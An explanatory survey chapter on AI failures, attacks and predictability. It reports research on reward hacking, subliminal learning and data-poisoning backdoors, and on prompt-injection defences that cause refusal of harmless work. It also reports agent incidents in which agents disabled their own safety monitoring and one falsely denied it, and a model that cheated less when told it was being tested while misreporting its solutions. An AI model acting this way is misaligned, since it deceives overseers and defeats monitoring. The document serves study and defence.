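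Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate the model by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as useful to developers because it exposes flaws in their tests. The model then described reward hacking favourably in interviews, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to cheat, its misconduct scores were 0.37 to 0.55, higher than the 0.25 to 0.36 of models not trained on the documents. A different set of documents, which linked reward hacking to a particular style of moral reasoning, did steer what the model learned. Such training may create a new association more easily than it breaks an existing one. In both cases, what the model said about reward hacking did not reliably predict how cheating would change it.

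The evidence on inoculation prompting is mixed. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models cheated on nearly every task when the instructions pointed to the loophole, and almost never after the researchers removed that hint. But in a replication by the UK's AI Security Institute, which Jose and Stastny cite, inoculation had no measurable benefit. Dubiński and colleagues found that the inoculating instruction can become a cue for misaligned behaviour. After they trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly when instructed to, the same instruction led it to give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The rate was 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written its own training answers and 21.6% when another model had written them. The lower figure is probably more relevant to reinforcement learning, where models also learn from their own answers.

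Reward hacking doesn't always have such broad effects. When Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied it on real programming tasks, they found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. The outcome may depend on how clearly the model's earlier training associates the exploit with wrongdoing.

A method that suppresses one bad habit can strengthen another. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately gave models bad habits, then tested seven ways of training them to agree with themselves, for example across differently worded prompts. The two methods that worked best on emergent misalignment reduced it in about three quarters of runs. Sycophancy more often got worse, and fell in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method. The researchers suggest that such training removes unstable habits and reinforces stable ones.

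### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In July 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described a stranger way for unplanned behaviour to arise, which they called subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on those numbers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% afterwards, although the numbers never mentioned owls. Misalignment also passed from teacher to student, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

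The effect generally required the teacher and the student to start from the same model. A short calculation suggests why. Suppose that training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Let J be a matrix that records how much each output on the number task changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by JΔ. If the student starts from the same original weights, one gradient step towards the teacher's outputs changes its weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

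Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

so the student never moves away from the teacher. If Δ was itself one small gradient step towards the trait, the student's step can't weaken the trait either, at least for small enough steps. A student that starts from different weights has a different J, and the overlap can then be negative.

This argument covers only small steps and doesn't establish how strong the effect will be. Africa and Mani tried to include subliminal learning in their tests but dropped it because they could not produce it reliably across models and datasets. When subliminal learning does occur, people can't detect it by reading the training data, because the trait depends on a relationship between two sets of weights. The practical risk is greatest when developers train a model on the outputs of a closely related model.

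### The agent incidents of 2026

By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In the most serious case, in July, agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into another company's systems. The independent evaluator METR investigated and judged that their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored. In October OpenAI described two further cases, which ABC News covered in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. The agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, and one falsely denied doing so.

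OpenAI suggested that these two cases could be "benign" over-persistence, but conceded that it had no satisfying explanation. In that case, training had rewarded the agents for finishing tasks, and they removed an obstacle without any wider tendency to misbehave. Alternatively, training may have given them a general disposition to evade oversight or deceive people, as in the experiments on reward hacking. Both explanations involve a learned disposition, but they differ on how far the behaviour extends.

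An incident report can rarely show whether an agent was over-persistent or had a broader disposition to misbehave, because the misconduct usually helped with the task. Situations where misconduct doesn't help would provide more useful evidence. An over-persistent agent should leave the monitoring alone if it isn't in the way, and should stop when given a clear prohibition or a permitted route to the same result. An agent with a broader disposition should sometimes deceive or sabotage even then, as the cheating models did when they framed a colleague. Developers could also run these tests on copies of the model saved before and after training on exploitable tasks. If misconduct rose only on tasks that the agents found hard to finish, that would be evidence for over-persistence. The false denial is only weak evidence for a broader disposition, because an over-persistent agent might also deny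 a violation to keep working.

In November 2026, Goodhart Labs, which tests AI agents for cheating, found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 worked for an average of 3.9 minutes when a shortcut was available and 12.3 minutes when none was. The difference suggests that cheating was not just a last resort for the model. But the sample was small, and tasks that offer a shortcut may differ from the others in other ways.

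Tests also become harder to interpret if a model behaves differently when told about them. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026), a researcher at Goodhart Labs, took a task on which Fable 5.2 often cheated and added one sentence to tell the model that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7% of runs, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 may have cheated less because it was responding to being tested, or because the sentence made clearer what the user wanted. A sentence that prohibited the cheating without mentioning a test would help to distinguish these explanations.

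peralice calls the findings very tentative, since they come from a couple of days' work and this comparison used a single task. Across the whole benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. At first, the runs that the automatic graders had marked as cheating looked like grading errors, because the model's descriptions of its solutions seemed honest. A closer look showed that the numbers in those descriptions did not match the ones in its code.

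## How do attack and misuse exploit learned patterns?

Most of the failures described so far were accidental, but an attacker can also make a system fail deliberately by altering an input or planting training data. A criminal can use a system that works correctly to do harm. An organisation can also use a system in good faith for a decision that the system's data cannot support. Only the first of these problems depends on making the system fail, and each needs a different remedy.

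### Inputs altered to cause an error

An adversarial input is an ordinary input that someone has changed slightly to make a system give a wrong answer. Buckner's *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* describes a well-known case in which researchers altered a photograph of a panda too subtly for people to notice, and a network labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. An image altered to fool one network often fools others trained on different data, and often into the same wrong answer. Many researchers first blamed overfitting, but the quirks of a single network would not explain why different networks make the same mistake.

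*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that these alterations exploit real patterns that people cannot see. The paper defines a feature as a function f that turns an input x into a number. If the label y is +1 or −1, a feature is useful when the average of y·f(x) is above zero, and robust when that average stays above zero even after an opponent makes the worst permitted small change to every input.

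A feature can be very useful without being robust. Suppose an image consists of 10,000 values, each varying independently with a standard deviation of 1. In one class, half the values average 0.02 above a common baseline and the other half 0.02 below it, in a fixed pattern. In the other class, the pattern is reversed. Nobody could see this difference, but if we add the values that are higher in the first class and subtract the rest, the total averages 200 for the first class and −200 for the second, with a standard deviation of 100. The sign of the total identifies the class 97.7% of the time. If an attacker shifts every value by 0.04 toward the other class's pattern, accuracy falls to 2.3%.

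To test whether networks learn such features, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each photograph until a trained network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary photographs, when guessing would score 10%. In a second version, they gave every picture from a given class the same wrong label, so a network that went by what people see would have been wrong on nearly every ordinary photograph. The network trained on these pictures still scored 43.7%. The invisible features must therefore carry real information about the classes.

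Some adversarial inputs work differently, as Ilyas and colleagues concede. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tested whether alterations that fooled one network also affected four others that differed only in their random seeds. With the weakest attacks, about 64% of the successful alterations had little effect on the other networks, so they exploited a flaw specific to one network. With attacks eight times as strong, the figure was 0.2%. A new network trained on pictures designed to fool only one network also learned almost nothing, reaching 11.3% accuracy compared with 62.0% for ordinary adversarial pictures. Each explanation therefore holds for some attacks, and invisible features matter more when the opponent can change more of the input.

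### Knowledge or artefact?

A network may not be making a mistake by using the invisible features if they help it predict the right answer. Buckner suggests that some could be artefacts, predictive patterns that come partly from how an instrument or a network processes its input. A lens flare in a photograph contains information about where the light was, but there was no flare in the scene. On one of Buckner's cycling routes, sunlight flickering through a forest reliably set off a visual migraine. The shimmering pattern was a perfect sign of that forest, even though it wasn't part of it.

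A feature that people can't see isn't necessarily an artefact either. Some birds can distinguish colours that humans can't, so plumage that looks dull to us may contain a signal that matters to them. Buckner speculates that networks may likewise predict how proteins fold by using real patterns that span the whole molecule and that people cannot grasp.

Researchers could look for artefacts by working out which design choices produce which features, or by checking whether very different methods find the same feature. They could also change the feature and see whether anything else changes. For instance, treating the migraine would not change the trees. Buckner thinks this last test may be too strict for some sciences.

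The relabelling experiment shows only that the features predict well within the same collection of photographs, so it does not settle the question. The answer matters less for security, because even a real feature is a poor basis for a decision if an opponent can reverse it easily and unnoticed.

### Poisoned training data

In data poisoning, an attacker adds examples to the training data to change what a system learns. The aim is often a backdoor, which makes the system misbehave only when an input contains a particular trigger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can strengthen the poison's effect rather than dilute it, as one would expect it to.

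Their clearest experiment used a harmless trait and relied on subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through unrelated data. They told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A copy of the original model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction, the copy gave German answers to 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training for just as long on the 5,000 Michael lists alone had no such effect.

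Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name always appear together, so nothing in the data shows which of them goes with German. Training mostly links German to the task, which makes up far more of the input than the name does, and the link has no effect in ordinary conversation. The clean lists are counterexamples to it, so they leave the name as the better explanation. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the share of the trait that appears in response to the trigger is

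L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

where q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give an L of 0.03 on their own and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean ones. Unrelated clean data (q = 0) leaves it at 0.03.

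Adding clean training data also strengthened the effects of poisoning in experiments without subliminal learning. In one, a small network learned from poisoned images to read certain digits as 7 when they had a white patch. It also misread 9.8% of other patched digits as 7, and this rose to 60.5% when the training data included clean images as well. In another experiment, a language model was trained on poisoned examples that showed reward hacking under an instruction permitting it. When given that instruction, the model produced misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, compared with 15.7% when the training data also included clean examples.

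The language models were small, and the researchers built the poisoned data themselves, so nobody yet knows how often this happens in ordinary training. One of the models also learned the German habit from poisoned data alone when there was enough of it. But the result undermines a natural way to screen data, training a model on a suspicious batch to see whether it misbehaves. A batch can pass that test and still create a backdoor once developers mix it with the rest of their data.

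### Defences that rely on surface cues

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places instructions in emails or web pages to take control of an agent that reads them. Developers can fine-tune models on harmless and malicious examples to help them resist. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested how this training affects an agent's ordinary work. They gave small open models 97 harmless tasks in areas such as banking and travel, with a limit of ten steps for each.

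| Model | Defence training | No valid first action | Ran out of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3 | StruQ | 77.3% | 19.6% |
| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 47.4% | 36.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta SecAlign | 5.2% | 14.4% |
| Mistral | None | 2.1% | 49.5% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 76.3% | 85.6% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 46.4% | 99.0% |

Models trained with StruQ mostly produced malformed commands at the first step, while those trained with SecAlign refused to use their tools. In a separate test, the four defence-trained models refused between 25% and 71% of harmless technical texts that contained words such as "bypass" or "override", while the same models without defence training refused none. Llama 3's refusal rate on a set of difficult attacks even fell, from 83% without defence training to 37% with StruQ and 27% with SecAlign.

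Li and Zhao attribute all of this to shortcuts. The refused technical texts are good evidence for that, because alarming words seem to have outweighed a harmless meaning. The failures at the first step are less direct evidence, since the agent had not yet read any outside text, and they may show that the training damaged tool use more generally. Agents could also recover from these failures. Llama 3 with StruQ usually started badly but finished within the limit on about 80% of tasks, although finishing doesn't guarantee that the work was right. Meta SecAlign did almost no harm to ordinary work, so a defence does not have to do this much damage. A developer can find out how much damage a defence does only by testing the defended agent on complete tasks as well as on attacks.

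### Malicious use of a system that works

An AI agent that finds a way into a company's network for a criminal has done what its user asked. There may be no wrong pattern to correct, and making the agent more reliable would make it more useful to the criminal. Developers can restrict access, monitor for abuse and train models to refuse harmful requests, while potential victims can fix their security weaknesses. But refusal is a learned behaviour, so a malicious user may also attack the system by looking for requests that it fails to recognise as harmful.

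Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using agent software designed for testing an organisation's own defences. The agency said the attacks exploited no new weaknesses, but AI was making them faster, cheaper, more numerous and more persistent. This agrees with the NCSC's judgement in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change what attackers want.

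*UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported earlier in November that software makers were discovering far more flaws but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The two reports are compatible, because attackers can do more damage with old weaknesses without using the new discoveries. The same abilities also help defenders find and fix flaws faster, so a test of how well an agent finds flaws can't show whether releasing it will do more good than harm.

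### Predictions that the data cannot support

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) examine systems that predict something about a person's future and help decide how an institution treats that person. Courts use them when deciding whom to detain before trial, and employers when choosing whom to interview. The researchers studied eight such systems and raised seven objections that they believe better engineering cannot remove.

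One objection is that the data often measure the wrong thing. A court wants to know whether a defendant will commit a crime, but its records show arrests, which also depend on where the police patrol. An employer may want someone considerate to colleagues but have only the sales figures of people it has already hired. Past treatment can also distort the data. One hospital algorithm rated patients with asthma as less likely to be readmitted, because hospitals had been sending them to intensive care, where they got better treatment.

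A correct prediction may still not show what to do. Two students can be equally likely to drop out, one because of poor marks and the other because they are moving to another city. Tutoring would help only the first.

Wang and colleagues also argue that nobody can predict individual lives accurately. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to assess defendants, had access to 137 features, but a simple model with two features did about as well, as did people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. Moderate accuracy can lead to many wrong decisions about individuals. Suppose 50 people in 1,000 will commit a violent crime, and a tool correctly classifies 70% of those who will and 70% of those who won't. It will flag 35 of the 50, but also 285 of the other 950, so only about 11% of the people it flags will commit a violent crime.

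Even well-calibrated predictions can distribute errors unevenly between groups. For example, a tool might label people high or low risk, and in each of two groups, 60% of those labeled high risk and 10% of those labeled low risk might reoffend. If half of the first group and a fifth of the second reoffend overall, the tool must label 80% of the first group and 20% of the second high risk. Among people who do not reoffend, it then labels 64% of the first group high risk and 10% of the second, a difference that better calibration cannot remove.

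The researchers' example of a hospital tool for predicting sepsis is weaker evidence that lives are unpredictable. The developer claimed an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, and a later study found 0.63. But sepsis is a biological condition, so the gap probably has more to do with using the tool in new hospitals.

Wang and colleagues conclude that people should presume such systems illegitimate until the developer answers the objections. But the human alternative may be worse. They acknowledge that human judgement is inconsistent, costly and often biased, and that fixed official rules can be crude. The COMPAS comparison used volunteers instead of judges, so it doesn't show that judges would do as well as the tool. Wang and colleagues point to other options, such as simple scoring rules that people can apply by hand, or a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. They also accept that a flawed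 system might be legitimate if every alternative would cause other serious harms.

That concession seems right, and it means the case against any particular system depends on a comparison. We can reasonably expect whoever introduces the system to provide that comparison, especially if the people affected can't go elsewhere. But showing that the system makes mistakes is not enough to justify keeping a human process whose mistakes nobody has measured.

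### Cases that an opponent chooses

People who know that a system will be used to assess them have a reason to change what it measures. The COMPAS questionnaire asks defendants whether they agree with statements about using violence, and they can easily guess which answer looks better. A defendant who chooses an answer for that reason is tailoring the input to get a better output, as an attacker would, though without hacking the software.

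The guarantee from a held-out test holds only for cases drawn at random, so it does not cover cases someone has chosen. Even if a system is rarely wrong on ordinary inputs, someone who keeps trying such inputs at random will eventually find an error and can then use it repeatedly. An attacker who deliberately searches for errors will usually need far fewer attempts.

Crawford and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one that had undergone adversarial training, in which a network learns from altered images with their correct labels. The ordinary network was more accurate on unaltered photographs, at 94.1% versus 87.8%, but under attack its accuracy fell to 0.7%, while the adversarially trained network's fell to 61.6%. Choosing between them by their accuracy on unaltered photographs would therefore have favored the network that was far easier to fool. When the researchers doubled the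 maximum change to each pixel, the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 14.2%. A score under attack therefore applies only to the kinds of attack tested, and a real opponent can try others.

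## How well can failures be predicted?

A system that makes mistakes can still be useful if people know which cases it will get wrong, because they can handle those cases another way. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving cars that perform equally well on average, at 62.5%. The first car's performance depends only on how winding the road is, and the second's only on how foggy it is. Both conditions matter for the next two cars, and the last two show no simple pattern. The owner of the first car could keep to straight roads, but the owner of the last wouldn't know which trips to avoid.

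### What predictability means

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* calls an output valid if it has whatever property the user cares about, such as being correct or safe. Each output has some probability of being valid, given the current case and the history of earlier inputs, outputs and results. Predictability is how well someone with limited resources could estimate that probability. The unpredictability of a system is

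min over q in F of E[S(q(H), v)]

H is the history, including the current case, and v is 1 if the output turns out to be valid and 0 otherwise. F is the set of predictors that someone could build with a given amount of data and computing power, and q is one of them. S is a penalty for inaccurate forecasts, commonly the Brier score, (q − v)², which is lowest on average when the forecast equals the true probability.

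Suppose a car completes every trip on straight roads and none on winding roads, and 62.5% of its trips are on straight roads. A predictor that knows the route is never wrong, so the unpredictability is 0. Now suppose another car has a 62.5% chance of completing any trip. The best forecast is always 0.625, with an average penalty of 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.234, and more data would not reduce it. In practice, it is hard to tell real chance from a pattern nobody has found yet, so a system that looks unpredictable now may become predictable with a better predictor.

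A system that always fails is perfectly predictable too, so predictability has to be weighed against performance. The paper proposes looking for a system's "validity envelope", the largest set of conditions in which it performs well enough and its success can be forecast accurately enough.

### Assessors

An assessor is a separate model that predicts whether a given system will succeed on an input. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) evaluates language models and assessors as pairs. To see why, suppose model A answers 80% of questions correctly, but no assessor can predict which ones. Model B answers only 60% correctly, but its assessor always predicts which ones. A user who can accept errors in at most 5% of answers can't use A at all, but can use B for the 60% of questions that it answers correctly.

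Real assessors fall between these extremes. They give each question a predicted probability of success, and the user rejects questions below some threshold. Raising the threshold rejects more questions and should improve accuracy on the rest. Plotting accuracy against the share of questions rejected gives an accuracy-rejection curve. Pacchiardi and colleagues use this curve to find the predictably valid region, which is the share of questions that remain once errors have fallen to an acceptable level.

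In the tests, the assessor had to make its prediction without seeing the model's answer. This makes it possible to avoid running a model that will probably fail, and it keeps persuasive wrong answers from misleading the assessor.

The researchers paired each of 41 language models with 12 simple assessors, which learned to predict from numerical summaries of a question's text whether the model would answer it correctly. Most assessors did little better than chance, and the best had an AUROC of about 0.7. If the user accepted errors in 20% of answers, the best pairs did fairly well, partly because the most accurate model already answered 75% of the questions correctly. The share of questions on which the pairs could stay within the error limit shrank drastically when the limit was 10%, and almost vanished below 5%. Results were even worse on a second set of questions that the assessors had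 not trained on.

These assessors' poor results show that a question's wording, summarised in this way, is a weak predictor of failure. Language models' failures may still be predictable, since the assessors were meant as a starting point for other researchers.

### Difficulty and error

The difficulty of a question should be a better guide. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested this on 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. The models added numbers, solved anagrams, answered questions about geography and science, and reorganised information such as schedules. The researchers estimated each question's difficulty from features such as the number of digits to carry, and used a survey to match these estimates to what people find hard.

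Models made more errors on harder questions. But as developers made models larger and trained them to follow instructions, most of the improvement came on hard questions, and some errors on easy ones remained. For example, GPT-4 did better than its predecessor on questions of medium and high difficulty but not clearly better on easy ones. With few exceptions, the models had no range of difficulty in which a user could safely assume the answer was right.

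The later models also avoided fewer questions. They usually gave a plausible wrong answer where early models had often given none, and they did not avoid hard questions much more often than easy ones. Grading that gives no credit for abstaining would encourage this. The comparison makes the early models look somewhat better than they were, because much of what the researchers counted as avoidance was text that didn't address the question. Still, a user can easily recognise such text as a failure, unlike a plausible wrong answer.

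The experiments left out models that use tools or reason at length before answering, so the error rates are now mainly of historical interest. It is still unclear whether people can safely rely on models for easy questions, but newer tests provide some evidence.

### ADeLe: eighteen scales of difficulty

A single measure of difficulty can't explain why a model solves an olympiad problem but fails an easier question about chemistry. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits difficulty into 18 scales, using a method called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). Eleven scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other people's minds. Five cover areas of knowledge. The last two describe how unusual a question is and how much work it requires. The amount of work matters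 because each step adds a chance of error. A model that gets 95% of simple additions right will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time, even though all ten require the same mathematical ability.

Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l−1) could answer a question at level l, or one in 1,000 at level 4. The researchers have not yet calibrated the scales against real populations. The same question can score high on one scale and low on another. A puzzle about a girl who looks for her marble in the wrong place, because someone moved it while she was away, might score 4 for understanding minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

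GPT-4o scored 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on all 18 scales, using a written guide for each scale. As a check, five of the researchers scored samples of the questions. Agreement between GPT-4o's scores and their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.7 usually counts as good.

To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers calculate its success rate at each level of that scale. They use only questions whose other demands are no higher than that level, so that a failure is less likely to have another cause. They then fit a falling S-shaped curve to these rates. The ability score is the level at which the model is expected to succeed half the time, so a model that scores 4 is expected to fail about half of these questions at level 4. The model's 18 scores form its ability profile.

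Comparing a model's ability profile with a test's demands helps explain results that seem to conflict. One of the 15 models in the study, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 14 billion weights, got 90.5% on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K but 13.3% on the hard part of another, OlymMATH. Its ability levels were 4.5 for quantitative reasoning and 4.3 for logical reasoning. A typical GSM8K question requires only level 2 in quantitative reasoning and level 1 in logical reasoning, while a typical hard OlymMATH question requires about level 4 on several scales and sometimes level 5. The model got only 59.1% on GPQA, whose questions require less reasoning than the easy part of OlymMATH but much more scientific knowledge. Someone who knew only that all these benchmarks test "reasoning" could not have predicted these differences.

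To predict success on individual questions, the researchers trained an assessor for each model. Its inputs were the question's 18 scores and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They tested the assessors on new questions from familiar tasks, on tasks left out of training, and on whole benchmarks left out of training. The table gives the average results for the 15 models, with more accurate models weighted more heavily. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates.

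| Test of the assessor | AUROC | Calibration error | Successes rejected in order to catch 80% of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 | 29% |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.02 | 34% |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.04 | 46% |

The last column is an illustrative calculation that assumes the assessor's scores for successes and failures form two bell curves of equal width. On a new benchmark, a user who wanted to avoid four fifths of the failures would also have to give up nearly half of the correct answers.

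A language model fine-tuned to predict success from the text of the question did about as well as ADeLe on familiar tasks, but its AUROC fell to 0.79 on new tasks and dropped much more than ADeLe's on new benchmarks. This suggests that the demand scores depend less on correlations that hold only within one test. Microsoft's introductory article, *ADeLe*, reports that the method predicts performance on unfamiliar tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. That figure should be treated with caution, because in the *Nature* paper 0.882 is GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar tasks, a different measure on an easier test.

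Part of ADeLe's success may also come from separating easy benchmarks from hard ones. GPT-4o got 98.9% on a benchmark of date calculations and 27.2% on one about chemistry. If a test contained equal numbers of questions from both, an assessor that used only the subject would have an AUROC of about 0.88, even though it could not predict which chemistry questions GPT-4o would get wrong. The mixture in ADeLe is less extreme, and identifying hard subjects is still useful. But someone who uses the model only for chemistry will probably get weaker predictions than the overall figures suggest.

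The first version covers only text, has few good questions at level 5 or above, and used models that are now old. Zhou and colleagues designed the scales so others can add higher levels without changing the existing ones.

### Failures on easy questions

ADeLe predicts most failures on questions with high demands. *Humanity's First Exam* provides evidence about failures on easy questions, which it presents in groups of four variants. The five best of its 18 models averaged about 97% on a single try. If errors on the four variants are independent, a model with this accuracy gets all four right 0.97⁴ = 88.5% of the time.

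That calculation is based on one try at each variant, while Kelly and colleagues required four. Under this stricter rule, the models still averaged 85.8%, close to 88.5%, because their errors tend to recur on the same questions. The extra tries would make no difference for a model that got each question either always right or always wrong.

Some models answer more consistently than others. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.9% of the questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right all four times, so it rarely gave a mixture of right and wrong answers. For the smaller GPT-6 Luna, the figures were 85.4% and 60.9%. Asking the same question several times would therefore expose many of Luna's errors, because its answers would disagree, but almost none of Astra's. As models become more consistent, users lose this simple way of detecting mistakes, although errors that always recur are in principle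 easier for an assessor to learn.

A model's success on one question only weakly predicts its success on a very similar one. When questions were grouped into sets of four variants, each of the 12 best models had a share of error-free groups only 1.9 to 7.8 percentage points higher than it would be if failures on the variants were unrelated. Other models' errors on the same question can be a better predictor. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. Models failed on that variant in 78 of 108 runs, and on the other three variants only 11 times in total.

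Across 19 kinds of question, models tended to do worse on the kinds that people did better on (a rank correlation of −0.64). Models almost always solved logical deduction questions, which people did worst on, but did poorly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which were among the easiest tasks for people. The correlation may be weaker for ordinary questions, since the writers selected for failures. Still, it is a reason to doubt that scales based on how many people can answer a question, like ADeLe's, would work equally well for pictures.

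A model's settings also affect which questions it gets wrong. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, the share of question groups it answered without any error fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones. An assessor trained on a model's results at one setting could therefore be badly wrong about its results at another.

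### Reliability of agents

Agents can fail in more ways than a model that answers single questions, because they take many steps and use tools that may break. Rabanser and colleagues divide agent reliability into four dimensions and measure them with 12 metrics. They ran 15 models on 165 general tasks from GAIA, involving web browsing and files, and on 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench.

| Dimension | Test | Main result |
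|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Five runs of each task | Low for all models, including the newest |
| Robustness | Tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Most models coped with failures and new formats, but many did worse with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Agents rated their own confidence after each task | Stated confidence matched success rates better in newer models, but did not always separate successes from failures |
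| Safety | A language model looked for broken rules and judged the harm | Newer models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

Consistency was low even though the researchers removed deliberate randomness from the models' outputs wherever the settings allowed. Small differences in how computers schedule and round calculations apparently changed some results. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task. Agents tended to take similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order.

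Robustness is accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. If accuracy falls from 60% to 48%, the score is 0.8. The score can miss changes in which tasks an agent completes. If rewording the instructions makes the agent fail ten tasks it used to complete and complete ten it used to fail, the score is still 1, although a user could no longer predict which tasks it would complete.

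Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide a rare disaster. They also show that faulty tests distort measures of predictability, because an agent that confidently solves a task but is marked wrong looks overconfident. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks, and the agents' calibration improved noticeably once those tasks were removed. Any test is also weaker evidence about later behaviour if the model detects signs that it is being tested.

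### Calibration and abstention

A system's confidence in an answer can be used to predict whether the answer is right. Its confidence is calibrated if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at other levels. To measure calibration error, researchers group answers by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 48 (80%) right. It gives another 40 with 60% confidence and gets 24 (60%) right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

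Calibration alone doesn't help a user decide which answers to trust. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Another model with the same accuracy might state 90% on half of its answers and 50% on the rest, and be right at those rates. The second model has a better Brier score, 0.17 compared with 0.21, where lower is better. This is why Rabanser and colleagues also measured discrimination, which is how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, using AUROC. Discrimination generally improved in newer models on the customer-service tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

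A developer can get a confidence figure from a language model by using the probabilities it gives to its tokens, asking it to state its confidence, or asking the same question repeatedly and measuring how often the answers agree in meaning. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite evidence that different methods often give conflicting results, and that training on human feedback can make confidence less accurate. Asking repeatedly also works poorly with a model that makes the same mistake every time.

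When a model's confidence scores are well calibrated, they can be used to calculate when it should abstain. If a wrong answer costs £200 and a human review costs £20, the system should hand over any case where its chance of being right is below 90%, because the expected cost of an error is then more than £20. An overconfident model, whose confidence is 95% on cases it gets right only 80% of the time, would keep those cases at an expected cost of £40 each, twice the cost of a review.

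Current models rarely abstain on easy questions that they get wrong. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues found that models declined to commit to a definite answer in only 4% of their failures. According to an AI judge, milder expressions of doubt appeared in 39% of the failures by Anthropic's models, 14% of those by Google's and 7% of those by OpenAI's. A second judge found less doubt overall but ranked the companies in the same order. Kelly and colleagues did not check the right answers for doubt, so we can't tell from these figures whether a hedged answer is more likely to be wrong.

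### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another approach is to check whether an input resembles the training data, and to reject it if it doesn't. In 2016 Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed a simple test that flags an input if the classifier gives even its most probable label a low probability. They found that this probability tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs and for inputs the network misclassifies. Other methods measure how much the network's internal activity on an input differs from its activity on training examples.

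A model's confidence can fail to flag inputs unlike its training data. In 2019 Matthias Hein and colleagues proved that common kinds of networks become almost fully confident on inputs far enough from the training data. Estimating directly how probable an input is can also mislead. In 2018 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained generative models on small photographs of animals and vehicles, and the models gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to the kind of photograph they were trained on.

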